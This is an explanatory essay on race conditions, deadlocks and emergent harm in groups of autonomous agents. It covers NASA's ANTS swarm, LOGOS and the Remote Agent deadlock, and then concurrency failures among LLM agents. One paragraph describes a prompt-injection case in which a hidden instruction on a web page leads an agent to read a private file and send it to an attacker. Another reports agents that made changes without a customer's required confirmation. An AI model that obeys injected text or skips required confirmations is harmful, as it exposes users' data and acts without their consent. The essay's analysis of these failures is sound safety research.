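# Harmful emergent behaviour and race conditions among autonomous agents, and when they cannot correct themselves

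## How agents that work alone can fail together

An autonomous agent is a program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal without step-by-step human instruction. A survey spacecraft can be one, and so can the software that adds and removes servers in a data centre. LLM agents are a newer kind, in which a large language model makes the decisions and acts through software tools. Engineers often run agents in groups, and a group can fail even when every agent does its own job correctly. The failure may be a race condition, in which the agents' actions interleave in a bad order, or harmful emergent behaviour, which arises from the agents' interaction and which nobody specified in any single agent. The agents themselves may be unable to prevent or repair either kind of failure.

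*Apoptosis and Self-Destruct* (2005), by Roy Sterritt of the University of Ulster and Mike Hinchey of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, describes a swarm of small spacecraft among the asteroids. One worker craft causes undesirable emergent behaviour merely by coexisting with other workers, and it fails to heal itself. Because the behaviour may endanger the scientific mission, a supervising craft eventually withdraws the worker's stay-alive signal, a repeated permission to continue without which the worker shuts itself down. Sterritt and Hinchey describe the case in only a few sentences and do not say what the harmful behaviour would be.

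### The swarm that never flew

The swarm came from a NASA concept study called ANTS. *ANTS (Autonomous Nano Technology Swarm)* (Curtis, Mica and colleagues, 2000) proposed sending 1,000 spacecraft, each under a kilogram, to the asteroid belt on solar sails. Each would carry one specialised instrument, so it would take a team of them to study an asteroid properly.

*Next Generation System and Software Architectures*, by Sterritt, Rouff and colleagues, describes three kinds of craft. About 80 percent are workers, which carry the instruments. Rulers hold models of the science the mission is meant to do and direct the workers. Messengers relay data between workers and rulers and back to Earth. When a worker's readings match a type of asteroid its ruler is looking for, an imaging craft goes to find the asteroid's exact position and build a rough model of it, which other craft use to steer around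 it. Mission control could not run any of this by radio. *Swarm-Based Space Exploration*, by Hinchey, Sterritt and colleagues, puts the round trip for a message at more than 40 minutes, too slow to prevent a collision.

The planners expected to lose 60 to 70 percent of the craft. Sterritt and Hinchey place those losses at the swarm's first entry into the belt, but Hinchey and colleagues spread them over the whole mission and attribute them mostly to collisions, since a craft with only a sail for thrust has trouble dodging. The second account better fits the ANTS team's engineering requirements. Clark, Rilee and colleagues (2004), in *PAM*, wanted a ten-year mission that would keep working through 10 percent attrition a year, which comes to about 65 percent lost by the end. A swarm that plans for such losses can deliberately give up one more worker with little harm to the mission, which few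 other systems can do.

Shutting a worker down was supposed to come after self-correction, which is the detection and repair of a fault by the agents themselves, without outside help. Truszkowski, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Developing Software for NASA Missions in the New Millennia*, list what that would involve. A team strikes a dead sensor off its list. A worker that has lost its instrument becomes a relay. A craft that detects corruption in its software asks another craft for a clean copy. All of these repairs start from something broken, and the troublesome worker in Sterritt and Hinchey's case may have nothing broken in it. A clean copy of the same software would bring the same trouble back. What remains is external termination, the ending of an agent's operation by a person, a supervising agent or a separate mechanism. (The ruler is outside the worker, though it is inside the swarm.)

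ANTS never flew. Sterritt and Hinchey expected a launch between 2020 and 2030, and Clark and colleagues wrote 2025 into their requirements. *Evaluation of Mother-Daughter Architectures for Asteroid Belt Exploration* (Vance, Thangavelautham and Asphaug, 2018) still described it as a concept. NASA's *Publications* page for ANTS was last updated in November 2010 and lists no paper newer than June 2007.

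NASA flies a far smaller swarm called Starling, which launched in July 2023 and consists of four satellites in low Earth orbit, each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes. NASA's *What is Starling* credits it with the first fully distributed autonomous operation of multiple spacecraft, and NASA was still running all four as a swarm in August 2026. Before the satellites choose which GPS signals to track, they exchange information by radio so that they all work from consistent information.

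### Ten units of fuel

That consistent picture is a form of shared state, meaning anything that more than one agent can read or change. For LLM agents, *CoAgent* (2026) gives the examples of a file on disk, a web page and the configuration of a server cluster. A fuel reserve can also be shared state, and using it as the example makes the arithmetic easy.

Suppose two craft, A and B, draw on one depot that holds 10 units of fuel. (These are not ANTS craft, which would have carried no fuel.) Each plans a manoeuvre that uses 6 units, and each performs two steps: it reads the recorded reserve, then writes back that figure minus 6. Either program is correct when it runs alone, and leaves a record of 4. Together the two manoeuvres need 12 units, more than the depot holds. Because each agent must read before it writes, the four steps can happen in six possible orders.

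| Order of the four steps | A reads | B reads | Final record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads, A writes, B reads, B writes | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| B reads, B writes, A reads, A writes | 4 | 10 | −2 |
| A reads, B reads, A writes, B writes | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| A reads, B reads, B writes, A writes | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B reads, A reads, A writes, B writes | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| B reads, A reads, B writes, A writes | 10 | 10 | 4 |

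In the top two rows, one agent finishes before the other starts (a serial order), and the record ends at −2. That figure is impossible, so anyone who looks at it knows something has gone wrong. In the other four rows, the record ends at a believable 4, although the craft have committed 12 units when only 10 were available.

Giving each agent a rule that it may proceed only if at least 6 units remain does not solve the problem. The rule works in a serial order, because the second agent finds 4 units and stands down. In the other four orders, both agents find 10 units, pass the check, and burn. The requirement that commitments never exceed the reserve is an invariant, a condition that must stay true throughout a system's operation, and neither agent can guarantee it alone.

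The fault is a race condition because the result depends on the uncontrolled order or timing of concurrent actions. The agent that writes last acts on a value that the other agent has since changed, which is called a stale read. Its write then erases the other agent's deduction, which is called a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026) defines a race between LLM agents in the same way, as two agents reading the same version of an item and both committing changes against that version, with no fresh read after the first commit. *S-Bus* treats whether the final state makes sense as a separate question, which is sensible because two agents can race on a document and still leave it readable.

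Software teams made of LLM agents can have the fuel problem with files. In an example from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, agent A reads a file of utility functions and starts writing a new feature that calls one of them. Meanwhile, agent B tidies the file and renames that function. Both agents do what they set out to do, but the program no longer runs because A's code uses the old name. Lost updates also occur in practice. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes a user of one agent toolkit whose parallel agents' updates did not combine properly, "causing some agent contributions to be missing from the final session state".

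Researchers disagree about how much races contribute to failures in LLM teams. Yang and colleagues cite failure rates between 41 and 86.7 percent for multi-agent systems on popular benchmarks. They attribute one large category, inter-agent misalignment, which makes up 36.9 percent of failures, to stale reads and inconsistent state. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) classifies inter-agent misalignment as a cognitive and coordination failure, and finds races largely absent from existing catalogues because current benchmarks rarely make agents contend for the same state. On that reading, races within this category account for at most 36.9 percent of failures, and an accurate count would require benchmarks that make agents contend for the same state more often.

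Timing can also stop work without corrupting anything. In a deadlock, each agent waits for something that only another waiting agent can provide. Craft A might hold the fuel record and wait for the antenna while craft B holds the antenna and waits for the fuel record. In a livelock, the agents keep reacting to one another but make no progress, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. Satellites under different operators could do the same when each moves to avoid the other. In a trial involving NASA's Starling and SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which also manoeuvre by themselves, NASA and SpaceX used a screening service through which one operator accepts responsibility for moving. Starling accepted it, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre to resolve a simulated close approach.

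### Why testing misses races

Six orders fit in a table. The number grows very fast, though, and lecture slides from York University give the formula. With *k* agents that take *n* steps each, the number of possible orders is

(*kn*)! / (*n*!)^*k*

The numerator counts every arrangement of all the steps. Dividing by the denominator removes the arrangements that put an agent's own steps out of order, since each agent performs its steps in a fixed sequence. Two agents with two steps each give 4!/(2! × 2!) = 6 orders, as in the table. Two agents with ten steps each give 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756. At one order per second, a tester would need a little over two days to try them all. A third agent with ten steps raises the count to about 5.6 trillion, which would take about 176,000 years to test at the same rate.

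Only the steps that touch shared state matter here, which reduces the number of possible orders to consider. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of three agents with four steps each, whose steps can run in about 35,000 orders. If only two of each agent's steps involve anything outside the agent, the number falls to 90. This reduction helps little with a large swarm. If each of 1,000 craft read and wrote one shared record just once, the number of possible orders would have more than 5,400 digits.

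The number of possible orders is only part of the reason that tests miss these faults. Suppose the two ten-step agents read the fuel record at their fifth step and write it at their sixth. Then 63,504 of the 184,756 orders, about a third, hide the overdraft, and a tester who drew orders at random would find one almost at once. But real machines tend to repeat the few orders that their usual speeds produce, and the bad ones may occur only through a coincidence of timing. If two agents each update the record once an hour, at a random moment, and a millisecond passes between each agent's read and its write, their updates will overlap roughly once in 1.8 million hours, or 200 years. A test suite will almost certainly miss the fault, but a fleet of ten thousand such pairs will encounter it about once a week.

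Testers can try to force a race condition. The University of Ottawa's *Object Oriented Software Engineering* suggests running the concurrent parts on hardware of different speeds, running many of them at once, or cutting a network connection. It also warns that people who test a system only from the outside often do not know how much concurrency it contains, and cannot always trigger a race.

Yang and colleagues point out that a language model reasons for seconds or minutes while its tools act in milliseconds, so an LLM agent's interval between reading and writing is thousands of times longer than in ordinary software. If that interval is one minute instead of one millisecond, the two hourly updates overlap about once in 30 hours. Races between LLM agents will therefore happen far more often in use than the classical kind, but they should also be easier to catch in testing, provided that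 somebody tests the agents together on the same files.

### Harm with no timing fault

Race conditions and unexpected emergent behaviour need different remedies, although Sterritt and Hinchey mention them together as accidents that an agent causes. A fairly simple way to tell them apart is to run the agents strictly one after another. If the harm disappears, it was a race, but better timing will not fix harm that persists in every serial order.

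Suppose a messenger craft can relay 100 units of data a day and each worker sends it 8. The craft can handle twelve workers, which send 96 units in total. A thirteenth raises the total to 104, so the backlog grows by 4 units every day, whatever order the workers transmit in. This happens without any stale reads or lost updates. Every worker passes any test that examines it alone, and any twelve of them pass when tested together.

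This resembles what Sterritt and Hinchey describe, a worker that does harm by coexisting with others. Self-correction might fail there because each worker that inspects itself finds nothing to repair. It is also unclear which worker causes the backlog. The thirteenth arrived last, but removing any one of the thirteen would fix the problem equally well.

With thirteen identical workers, the failure could fairly be called a planning mistake, since multiplying 13 by 8 would have been enough to predict it. But ANTS was to have 1,000 craft that learned from experience and changed their behaviour as they went, and Hinchey and colleagues concluded that traditional development methods could not fully predict the patterns that would emerge. The designers could not simply forbid emergence, because the interaction that was meant to make the swarm useful could also make it harmful. Curtis and colleagues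 hoped to get "desirable emergent behaviors" from the swarm through cooperation, central coordination or even a market among the craft.

### Four answers

Hinchey and colleagues want to find the fault before launch by using mathematical methods to predict how the agents will behave as a swarm. One such method is model checking, which automatically explores every reachable state of a model. Yang and colleagues would control access to shared state, ideally guaranteeing serializability, which means that every concurrent run gives the same result as some serial order. Truszkowski and colleagues rely on agents that repair themselves and one another. Sterritt and Hinchey add a means of stopping an agent from outside, and call self-destruction a last resort.

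Access control would have protected the fuel reserve, but it would not have helped the overloaded messenger. Checking the agents in advance could catch both problems, if harmful group behaviour can be predicted from the individual agents. Self-repair works only if the agents can detect that they are causing the failure and their automatic repairs end it rather than prolong it. A supervisor that can stop any agent still needs to know whether stopping that agent will end the harm.

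## The case for finding harmful interactions before agents run

Rouff, Hinchey and colleagues, in *Experiences applying Formal Approaches in the Development of Swarm-Based Space Exploration Systems*, argue that testing software on sample data rarely exposes a race condition. Engineers also cannot test a swarm of spacecraft in the asteroid belt before sending it there, and after launch ground controllers may be unable to see an error, let alone correct it. Rouff and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA may have lost because of one missing line of code.

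Researchers have proposed adding formal methods to tests and simulations. An engineer describes the agents in mathematical notation, states a property that should hold, and then proves it or has a program check it in every possible run. This takes a lot of skilled work, but a failed mission can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, so saving a single mission could repay a very large investment. In the late 1990s, NASA researchers tried this on two real systems and found race conditions in both that testing had missed.

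### The unnecessary page

The simpler case is LOGOS, the Lights Out Ground Operations System, which Rouff, Rash and Hinchey describe in *Experience Using Formal Methods for Specifying a Multi-Agent System*. It was a prototype at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in which ten software agents did the work of human satellite operators. One agent diagnosed faults on the satellite. When it could not resolve an anomaly, it passed the problem to a user interface agent, which showed it to anyone who was logged in. If nobody was logged in, the interface agent queried a database agent for the kind of specialist needed, and a pager agent paged one.

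After building the first version, the team described the agents in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation that sets out which messages each process can receive and what it does after each one. They wrote the description by hand, from the design documents and sometimes from the code. In doing so they noticed a race between two processes inside the interface agent, one handling logins and the other handling anomalies:

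1. A user enters a name and password, and the interface agent asks the database agent for the stored password.
2. Before the reply comes back, the fault agent reports an anomaly.
3. The anomaly process checks whether anyone has logged in. Nobody has yet. It then stalls before it can record that an anomaly is waiting.
4. The password arrives. The login process accepts it, looks for waiting anomalies, finds none on record and lets the user in.
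5. The anomaly process resumes, records the anomaly, has a specialist paged, and waits for somebody to log in.

The system now pages someone else while a user who could deal with the problem is at the console. Rouff, Rash and Hinchey point out that this is not fatal, since a person does get the page. But if the anomaly were urgent, the satellite would have to wait for the second person to respond.

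The violated invariant is that "an anomaly is waiting" and "a user has logged in" should never both be true. Each LOGOS agent already ran a regular housekeeping process, and the proposed repair adds a few lines to it that would look for the forbidden combination, send the anomaly to the user and clear the record. This would only limit how long the mistake lasted. The race could still happen, and the specialist's pager might go off before the repair ran. To prevent the race, each process would have to do its check and its update in one step that the other could not interrupt. The housekeeping check is a small piece of self-repair, and the team could write it only because they had learned from the formal work what to look for.

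The team found a second race in the same agent. If a user mistyped a password and tried again before the database answered, the agent held two entries under one name and could not tell which to delete. Filing each entry under its unique message number would fix this. The team also found many gaps in the design, such as the lack of a rule for what an agent should do if another never replied. They did this work after the system had been built, and found it so slow that they wanted software to do more of it.

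### How a model checker covers every order

A model checker is software of that kind. NASA used one called SPIN on its next case. SPIN takes a model in which each process has a finite number of states, combines the processes one step at a time, and builds every state that any interleaving can reach. It tests whether the required property holds. If the property fails, SPIN produces the exact sequence of steps that led to the failure, which an engineer can replay.

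This is feasible because many orders pass through the same states. The two craft that share a fuel record each run a ten-step program, and their steps can interleave in 184,756 orders. But each craft has only 11 possible positions in its program, so there are 121 pairs of positions. The few possible fuel values bring the total to fewer than 200 states. A computer can visit all of them almost instantly, including those in which both craft have read 10 units and are about to burn 6.

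Each additional craft multiplies the number of possible combinations of positions by 11, so a thousand craft would have 11^1000 combinations, a number with 1,042 digits. Engineers call this state explosion. SPIN reduces it by skipping sequences that differ only in the order of steps that do not affect one another, but the people who write the model must do most of the reduction themselves by leaving out details.

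### Five errors in the Remote Agent

Remote Agent was a program that flew NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft from general goals instead of a timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a plan, an executive carried out the plan by running many tasks at once, and a third component diagnosed faults. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used SPIN to check part of the executive in April and May 1997, two years before the flight.

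That part kept tasks from working against each other. One task might need the camera on while another tried to switch it off, so a task had to lock a condition in a table before bringing it about. A separate database recorded which conditions held on the spacecraft. If a locked condition failed unexpectedly, the two records disagreed, and a background process called the daemon had to detect this and interrupt the tasks that depended on the condition. The daemon normally slept until either record changed.

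Havelund and colleagues stated two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must stop. When they tried to verify these requirements, they found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the last was harmless code that ran twice. The four serious errors all came from unexpected interleaving. In one, the programmers had guarded against interruptions everywhere except in the release of a lock, so the daemon could interrupt a task at that point and the task would end with the lock still in place.

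Another of the four turned out to matter two years later. The daemon could miss a change that happened while it was busy with an earlier one, so the programmers had added an event counter, which went up with every change. The daemon was to sleep only if the counter had not moved. The fault lies between testing the counter and going to sleep:

1. The daemon compares the table with the database and finds that they agree.
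2. It tests the event counter. The figure has not changed, so the next instruction will be to sleep.
3. At this moment a condition fails on the spacecraft. The counter goes up and a wake-up signal goes out, but the daemon is still awake, so the signal does nothing.
4. The daemon goes to sleep. It has already passed the test that would have kept it awake.

The daemon now goes to sleep and misses the failure it is meant to detect, unless a later event wakes it. This is a stale read, as with the fuel record. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the sleep in a single critical section, a stretch of code that no other task can interrupt. The executive's programmers told them the analysis had found errors that testing would probably have missed.

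### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999, for an experiment planned to last two days. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team could see that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine on schedule. Its executive had stopped carrying out the plan, although its other components and the spacecraft were healthy.

The cause was the gap between test and sleep, in a different part of the executive. Two tasks took turns, each sleeping until the other signalled. One of them tested its counter, the other's signal arrived, and then the first went to sleep and missed it. The second task would wake only on a signal from the first, so the two were in deadlock. (Both tasks belonged to one agent, as did the two processes in LOGOS, but two separate agents that signal each other in this way could stall in the same manner.)

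Testing had not revealed the deadlock. Havelund and colleagues report more than 300 hours of system-level tests on the flight testbed, and JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) reports about 3,000 ground runs. If each run had even a one-in-1,000 chance of deadlock, that many runs would have exposed it with 95 percent probability. But test machines tend to repeat the same orderings of events, and the team had not anticipated the conditions in flight, so the clean ground runs were weak evidence that the next run would not deadlock.

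The Remote Agent was tested with care, and *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports 580 problem reports in two years. But the most realistic testbeds were scarce and ran no faster than the real spacecraft. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, according to *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues).

The designers had prepared for the possibility that Remote Agent would misbehave. A single command, either from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable it completely. All its communication with the rest of the flight software passed through a separate program, the RAX manager. When controllers ended the experiment, the manager first cut off that communication and then stopped Remote Agent. Nayak and colleagues write that this tight control helped convince the Deep Space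 1 project that it could easily take back its spacecraft.

When the team noticed the trouble on 18 May, they first sent Remote Agent's executive low-level commands to collect information about the fault, and then ended the experiment from the ground. JPL's count of 29 hours of operation puts the end at about 4 p.m., some nine hours after the problem became apparent. They could wait because the spacecraft was in no danger. By late that afternoon they knew the cause.

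They also wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it, because it had not been tested enough and because the project judged from experience on the ground that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. The second reason looks weak, since anyone relying on that experience would have expected no deadlock in the first place. But the project was generally cautious about late changes, because each one meant repeating tests and there was no longer time to do so. In the months before the flight, a review board had rejected 18 of the 66 changes put to it, including 6 of the last 10.

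The team designed a six-hour run to cover the remaining 30 percent of the objectives, tested it overnight, and prepared a procedure in case the deadlock came back. The deadlock did not recur, and Friday's run met the remaining objectives with the fault still in the onboard software, despite a separate problem with a lost message about the state of the engine.

This episode is the best evidence for looking for harmful interactions early. Once the spacecraft was in flight, the team was able to understand the fault within a day and write a correction, but did not send it to the spacecraft. If the fault had been found in 1997, the programmers would have had two years to test the correction.

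### A weekend with the source code

On the Friday of the second run, the Remote Agent team gave Havelund's group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error by formal methods, without saying where it was. The group decided to finish before the flight team returned on Monday. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to the others on Saturday afternoon, explaining the code's structure but not what they suspected. By Sunday morning the others had built a small model in Java, and a model checker had found the same deadlock that had happened in flight.

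The result is impressive, but the group had clues about where to look. They already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which narrowed the search a great deal. People located the suspect code and spent only about two hours reducing it to a model, and the model checker then proved that the code could fail. The 1997 work is better evidence of what a checker can find without such clues, because nobody knew then that the gap was there.

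The weekend model also left out some of the program's behaviour. The real event counter could increase without limit, which would give the checker infinitely many states to visit, so the group made the model's counter return to 0 after 2. As a result, three events in quick succession look the same as none in the model. The group accepted this simplification without proving that it preserved the errors in the original program.

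### What the check cost

The 1997 analysis reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's LISP code to a 500-line model, which took around 12 person-weeks over six weeks. Verification took about another week. A typical SPIN search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took no more than 20 seconds. Nearly all the work was in translating and simplifying the program by hand.

Bernard and colleagues describe a test campaign that took four engineers working half-time for six months, or about 52 person-weeks. The modelling took less than a quarter of that effort, but it covered only some of the core services of one of the three components.

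Havelund and colleagues made most of their simplifications informally. Every error they found in the model was also in the real code, but they could not know how many other errors the simplifications had removed from the model. The model also included only a few tasks, to keep the search small, which would be a serious omission for some kinds of harm. A model of the overloaded messenger with three or four workers would pass every check, because the backlog begins only with the thirteenth worker. Whether checking small groups can ever show that groups of every size are safe is partly a question of mathematical theory.

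The check also covered the code only as it stood in the spring of 1997. The group had set out to evaluate the technology, not to approve Remote Agent for flight, and lacked the resources to model the rest of the executive. Even a wider check at that time would have missed the deadlock, because the programmers wrote the code that failed after the analysis had ended. To catch it, someone would have had to repeat the check as the code changed, or at least search new code for the pattern that SPIN had already exposed, which would have taken much less work.

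Bernard and colleagues similarly recommended formal methods for Remote Agent's underlying engines, especially concurrent ones like the executive. Their tests had concentrated on the system's descriptions of the spacecraft, which would be new for every mission, and had checked the engines mostly as a side effect. Since the engines would stay the same from one mission to the next, many missions could share the cost of verifying them.

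Havelund's group built tools to reduce the work involved. One, Java PathFinder, translates Java programs into SPIN's language, and the group used it during the weekend experiment. Another replaced the endless counter with true-or-false facts, such as whether a task's remembered count equals the current one. It used an automatic prover to keep the simplified program a sound approximation of the original. A person still had to choose which facts to keep, and a poor choice could make the model too crude to be useful.

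### From a spacecraft to a swarm

The 1,000-craft ANTS proposal was a much harder problem. NASA's Formal Approaches to Swarm Technology (FAST) project looked for a method that could predict the behaviour of each craft and of the whole swarm. The method also had to track goals that changed during the mission, detect race conditions, and provide input for a model checker. Rouff, Hinchey and their FAST colleagues argued that a simulation can miss harmful behaviour that is possible, and that the purpose of formal analysis is to find such cases. They were replying to researchers who held that emergent systems were too complex for formal analysis and could only be simulated.

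The project surveyed methods and found only two that had been used to analyse the emergent behaviour of swarms. It chose four methods for a trial on the ANTS leader craft (also called rulers). The team knew CSP from LOGOS. Researchers had used WSCCS, the Weighted Synchronous Calculus of Communicating Systems, to model social insects, X-machines in cell biology, and Unity Logic on concurrent programs.

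| Method | What it offered | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| CSP | A description of messages within and between craft, good for finding races and easy to convert for a model checker | Any way to evaluate emergent behaviour |
| WSCCS | Probabilities and priorities for each action a craft might choose | A memory for changing goals, and effective tools for the emergent behaviour of more than two agents |
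| X-machines | A memory holding the craft's goals and its picture of its surroundings | A robust way to predict the behaviour of one or more craft |
| Unity Logic | Logical statements about each change of state, open to proof | An account of why a craft would choose an action |

Rouff and colleagues thought WSCCS had the greatest potential for predicting emergence. In their example, a leader is always communicating, reasoning or processing data, and each possible action has a relative frequency. Sending a message to a worker has a frequency of 50, while each kind of data processing has 16 or 17. These frequencies give the chance of moving from one state to another. A leader that is communicating has a 50 percent chance of communicating at the next step and a 25 percent chance each of reasoning or processing. A leader that is processing cannot go straight back to communicating, and is equally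 likely to reason or keep processing. Repeating the calculation over many steps shows that the leader spends a third of its time in each state.

That calculation is correct for one leader, given the frequencies the researchers supplied. To extend it to a group, they multiply the leaders' individual weights, which in effect treats each leader as choosing independently. But the harm comes from how craft affect one another, so a calculation of this form could not reveal that thirteen workers overload a messenger. Rouff and colleagues themselves judged that WSCCS was not yet robust enough to predict emergent behaviour.

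The FAST researchers concluded that no single formal method was enough and that four should be combined. In *Requirements of an Integrated Formal Method for Intelligent Swarms*, Hinchey, Rash and colleagues later combined them by describing a leader craft separately in each method and adding cross-references wherever two descriptions covered the same thing. They state that the combination can specify and even predict a swarm's emergent behaviour. But their worked example follows the states and messages of only one leader, and they ran out of money and time before they could integrate the methods more closely. Since ANTS never flew, nobody could compare a prediction with the swarm's actual behaviour. FAST made a good case that swarms need this kind of analysis, but did not show that anyone could yet do it for 1,000 craft.

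### Protocols for LLM agents

LLM agents pose a different problem because no readable program determines what they will do next. Engineers can still model the protocol around an agent, which is the set of rules for which messages it may send, which tools it may use, and when. They can then set a checker to treat every permitted action as possible at any moment. The check covers whatever the language model does, as long as something enforces the protocol.

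*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies model checking to five agent protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate work. Their system, AgentThread, extracts requirements from the protocols' documents, builds a model from them, and searches it for violations. It then replays each violation on real software where possible. Replaying violations is a useful advance on the informal models of the 1990s because it exposes false alarms produced by the model, though it cannot find faults that the model omits.

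They found 35 problems in the specifications, which they supported with 80 tests on real implementations, and another 30 that appeared only when protocols were combined. In their motivating example, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. One MCP server fetches the page, which contains a hidden instruction. The agent follows the instruction, using a second server to read a private file and then the first to send the contents to an attacker. Both servers work correctly and no message is malformed, so checking either server alone would miss the problem.

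This harm comes from interaction, but it needs an attacker, and the study checked security properties, not races. To find the kind of race that *S-Bus* defines, an engineer would have to state a different invariant, such as that no agent may overwrite a version it has not read. *AgentRFC* (2026) reports 33 specification-level violations across five protocols, but its method and subject overlap so much with those of Zheng and colleagues that it adds little independent support.

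Making a language model follow its protocol is a separate task from checking the protocol. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a software library that does both. It checks an agent's protocol when a programmer defines it, then enforces it while the agent runs by limiting the model at each turn to the tools the protocol allows. Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline customer-service tasks in which simulated customers pressed the agent to skip a required confirmation. A standard agent made changes without the customer's "yes" in 13 of the 50 tasks with gpt-4.1, and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never did, and its task success rate was not significantly different. Each task involved one agent and one customer, so the results show that enforcement can make an agent follow a checked rule, but not that a group of agents will interact safely.

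The wider evidence is thinner. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and rated the certainty of the evidence very low for seven of the field's nine main findings. It found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task, and it describes specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but the danger will remain as long as some translations are wrong, because a checker can correctly prove the wrong property and miss the real fault.

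Language models might nevertheless remove much of the labour that the 1997 analysis required. *MASTA* (2026) presents a team of LLM agents that turns a plain-language description of a security protocol into a complete model for Tamarin, an established verification tool. A separate agent extracts the security requirements and writes them as statements to prove, so the agent that builds the model does not also judge it. If such systems prove reliable, engineers could check every new version of a protocol, and unchecked later code would be a much less serious problem than it was for the Remote Agent.

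For now, some designers of live systems use a lighter method than model checking. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes software that tests each message between negotiating agents against stated invariants while the agents run. The software does not try to prove anything about all possible states, because a live deployment has to respond quickly and at scale. It therefore gives up the main advantage of model checking, which is finding a bad order of events before it happens.

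## The case for controlling access to shared state

Checking agents in advance works only when somebody can model what they will do. Access control needs less foresight, because a mechanism between the agents and their shared state delays, rejects or reverses actions that would interleave badly, whatever the agents are trying to achieve. Database engineers have relied on such mechanisms since the 1970s, and Yang and colleagues think teams of LLM agents need them too.

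Yang and colleagues argue that the stale reads caused by a model's long thinking time often look like bad communication. Suppose agent A sends out a plan, agent B sends a correction, and agent C has already started on the original plan. They point out that C has acted on a stale read, because a mailbox is also shared state that other agents can write to.

Yang and colleagues limit the claim to agents that read or change the same things while they think. Agents with separate inputs may still plan or reason badly, and locks will not help with that. They also argue that better models will still need access control, since some conflict becomes almost certain as a team grows, however good the model is. A better model might learn to check the shared state again before it writes, which would shorten the dangerous interval, but another agent could still make a change between that check and the write.

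### What the failure counts measured

Yang and colleagues trace 36.9 percent of failures to stale reads and inconsistent state. The figure comes from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. Six human experts studied seven agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and sorted the failures into 14 modes under three headings: specification issues, inter-agent misalignment and task verification. Their labels agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This agreement shows that different people could apply the labels consistently, but it is little evidence of what caused the behaviour.

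None of the 14 modes is a race condition. Yang and colleagues added the "concurrency root" in a table that pairs MAST's category with their own explanation of it. *ToMAS* (2026) explains the same category differently, as agents failing to keep track of each other's roles, knowledge and intentions. The two explanations overlap, since an agent with a stale read has also lost track of what another agent did. To separate them, someone would have to rerun the same tasks with the agents acting strictly in turn and count how many failures disappeared.

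Many of these failures would probably remain. *CoAgent* lists MetaGPT, one of MAST's seven frameworks, among the systems that run one agent at a time, where races are unlikely. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's teams shared an orchestrator and a workspace, and that some of its failure modes, such as a conversation that resets, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. That connects these failures to sharing, but a conversation can reset without a timing error. MAST's figures have also been cited unreliably. *S-Bus* credits MAST with finding that consistency errors cause 23 to 31 percent of failures in LangGraph, which is not one of the seven frameworks.

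Better evidence comes from experiments that change the access rules but keep the task the same. Yang and colleagues cite one on a coding system called CAID, in which a team scored 63.3 percent when its agents worked in isolated copies of the code and 55.5 percent when they shared one workspace. A single agent scored 57.2 percent, slightly better than the team in the shared workspace. Another system, CodeR, solved 22 percent of its problems with a task graph that put dependent work in order and 10 percent without it, although some of that gain may have come from the graph also helping to divide up the work. The 36.9 percent figure for inter-agent misalignment does not measure races, because treating it that way means reinterpreting the category. But races do seem to harm LLM teams' performance enough to be worth preventing.

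### A bad image that nobody repaired

*CoAgent* describes a race measured on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers on which Kubernetes runs and manages many services. Each service has a deployment, a record that names the packaged program (the image) the servers should run.

A faulty update had left three deployments (geo, profile and reservation) running a bad image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected deployment. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic. The canary had to use whatever image geo was running.

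| Time in seconds | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4.5 | A lists the deployments | A finds three to repair |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary from that image | A fourth deployment is now on the bad image, and A's list does not include it |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three deployments on its list | The canary keeps the bad image |

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident it had been asked to fix. The canary had no running copies yet, so it would trigger no alarm until the next release sent real users to it.

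Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this result. If A had finished first, B would have copied a good image, and if B had finished first, A would have found four bad deployments and repaired them all. A more capable model would probably have done the same as these agents, because each step was correct given the cluster's state at the time.

### Why separate write areas do not help

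A common precaution is to have each agent change different things. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, prompts the agents in a team to work on different sets of files. The agents in the canary case already followed this rule, since A changed only existing deployments and B only created a new one. The problem came from the information they read. B relied on an image that A was about to replace, and A relied on a list that B was about to make incomplete.

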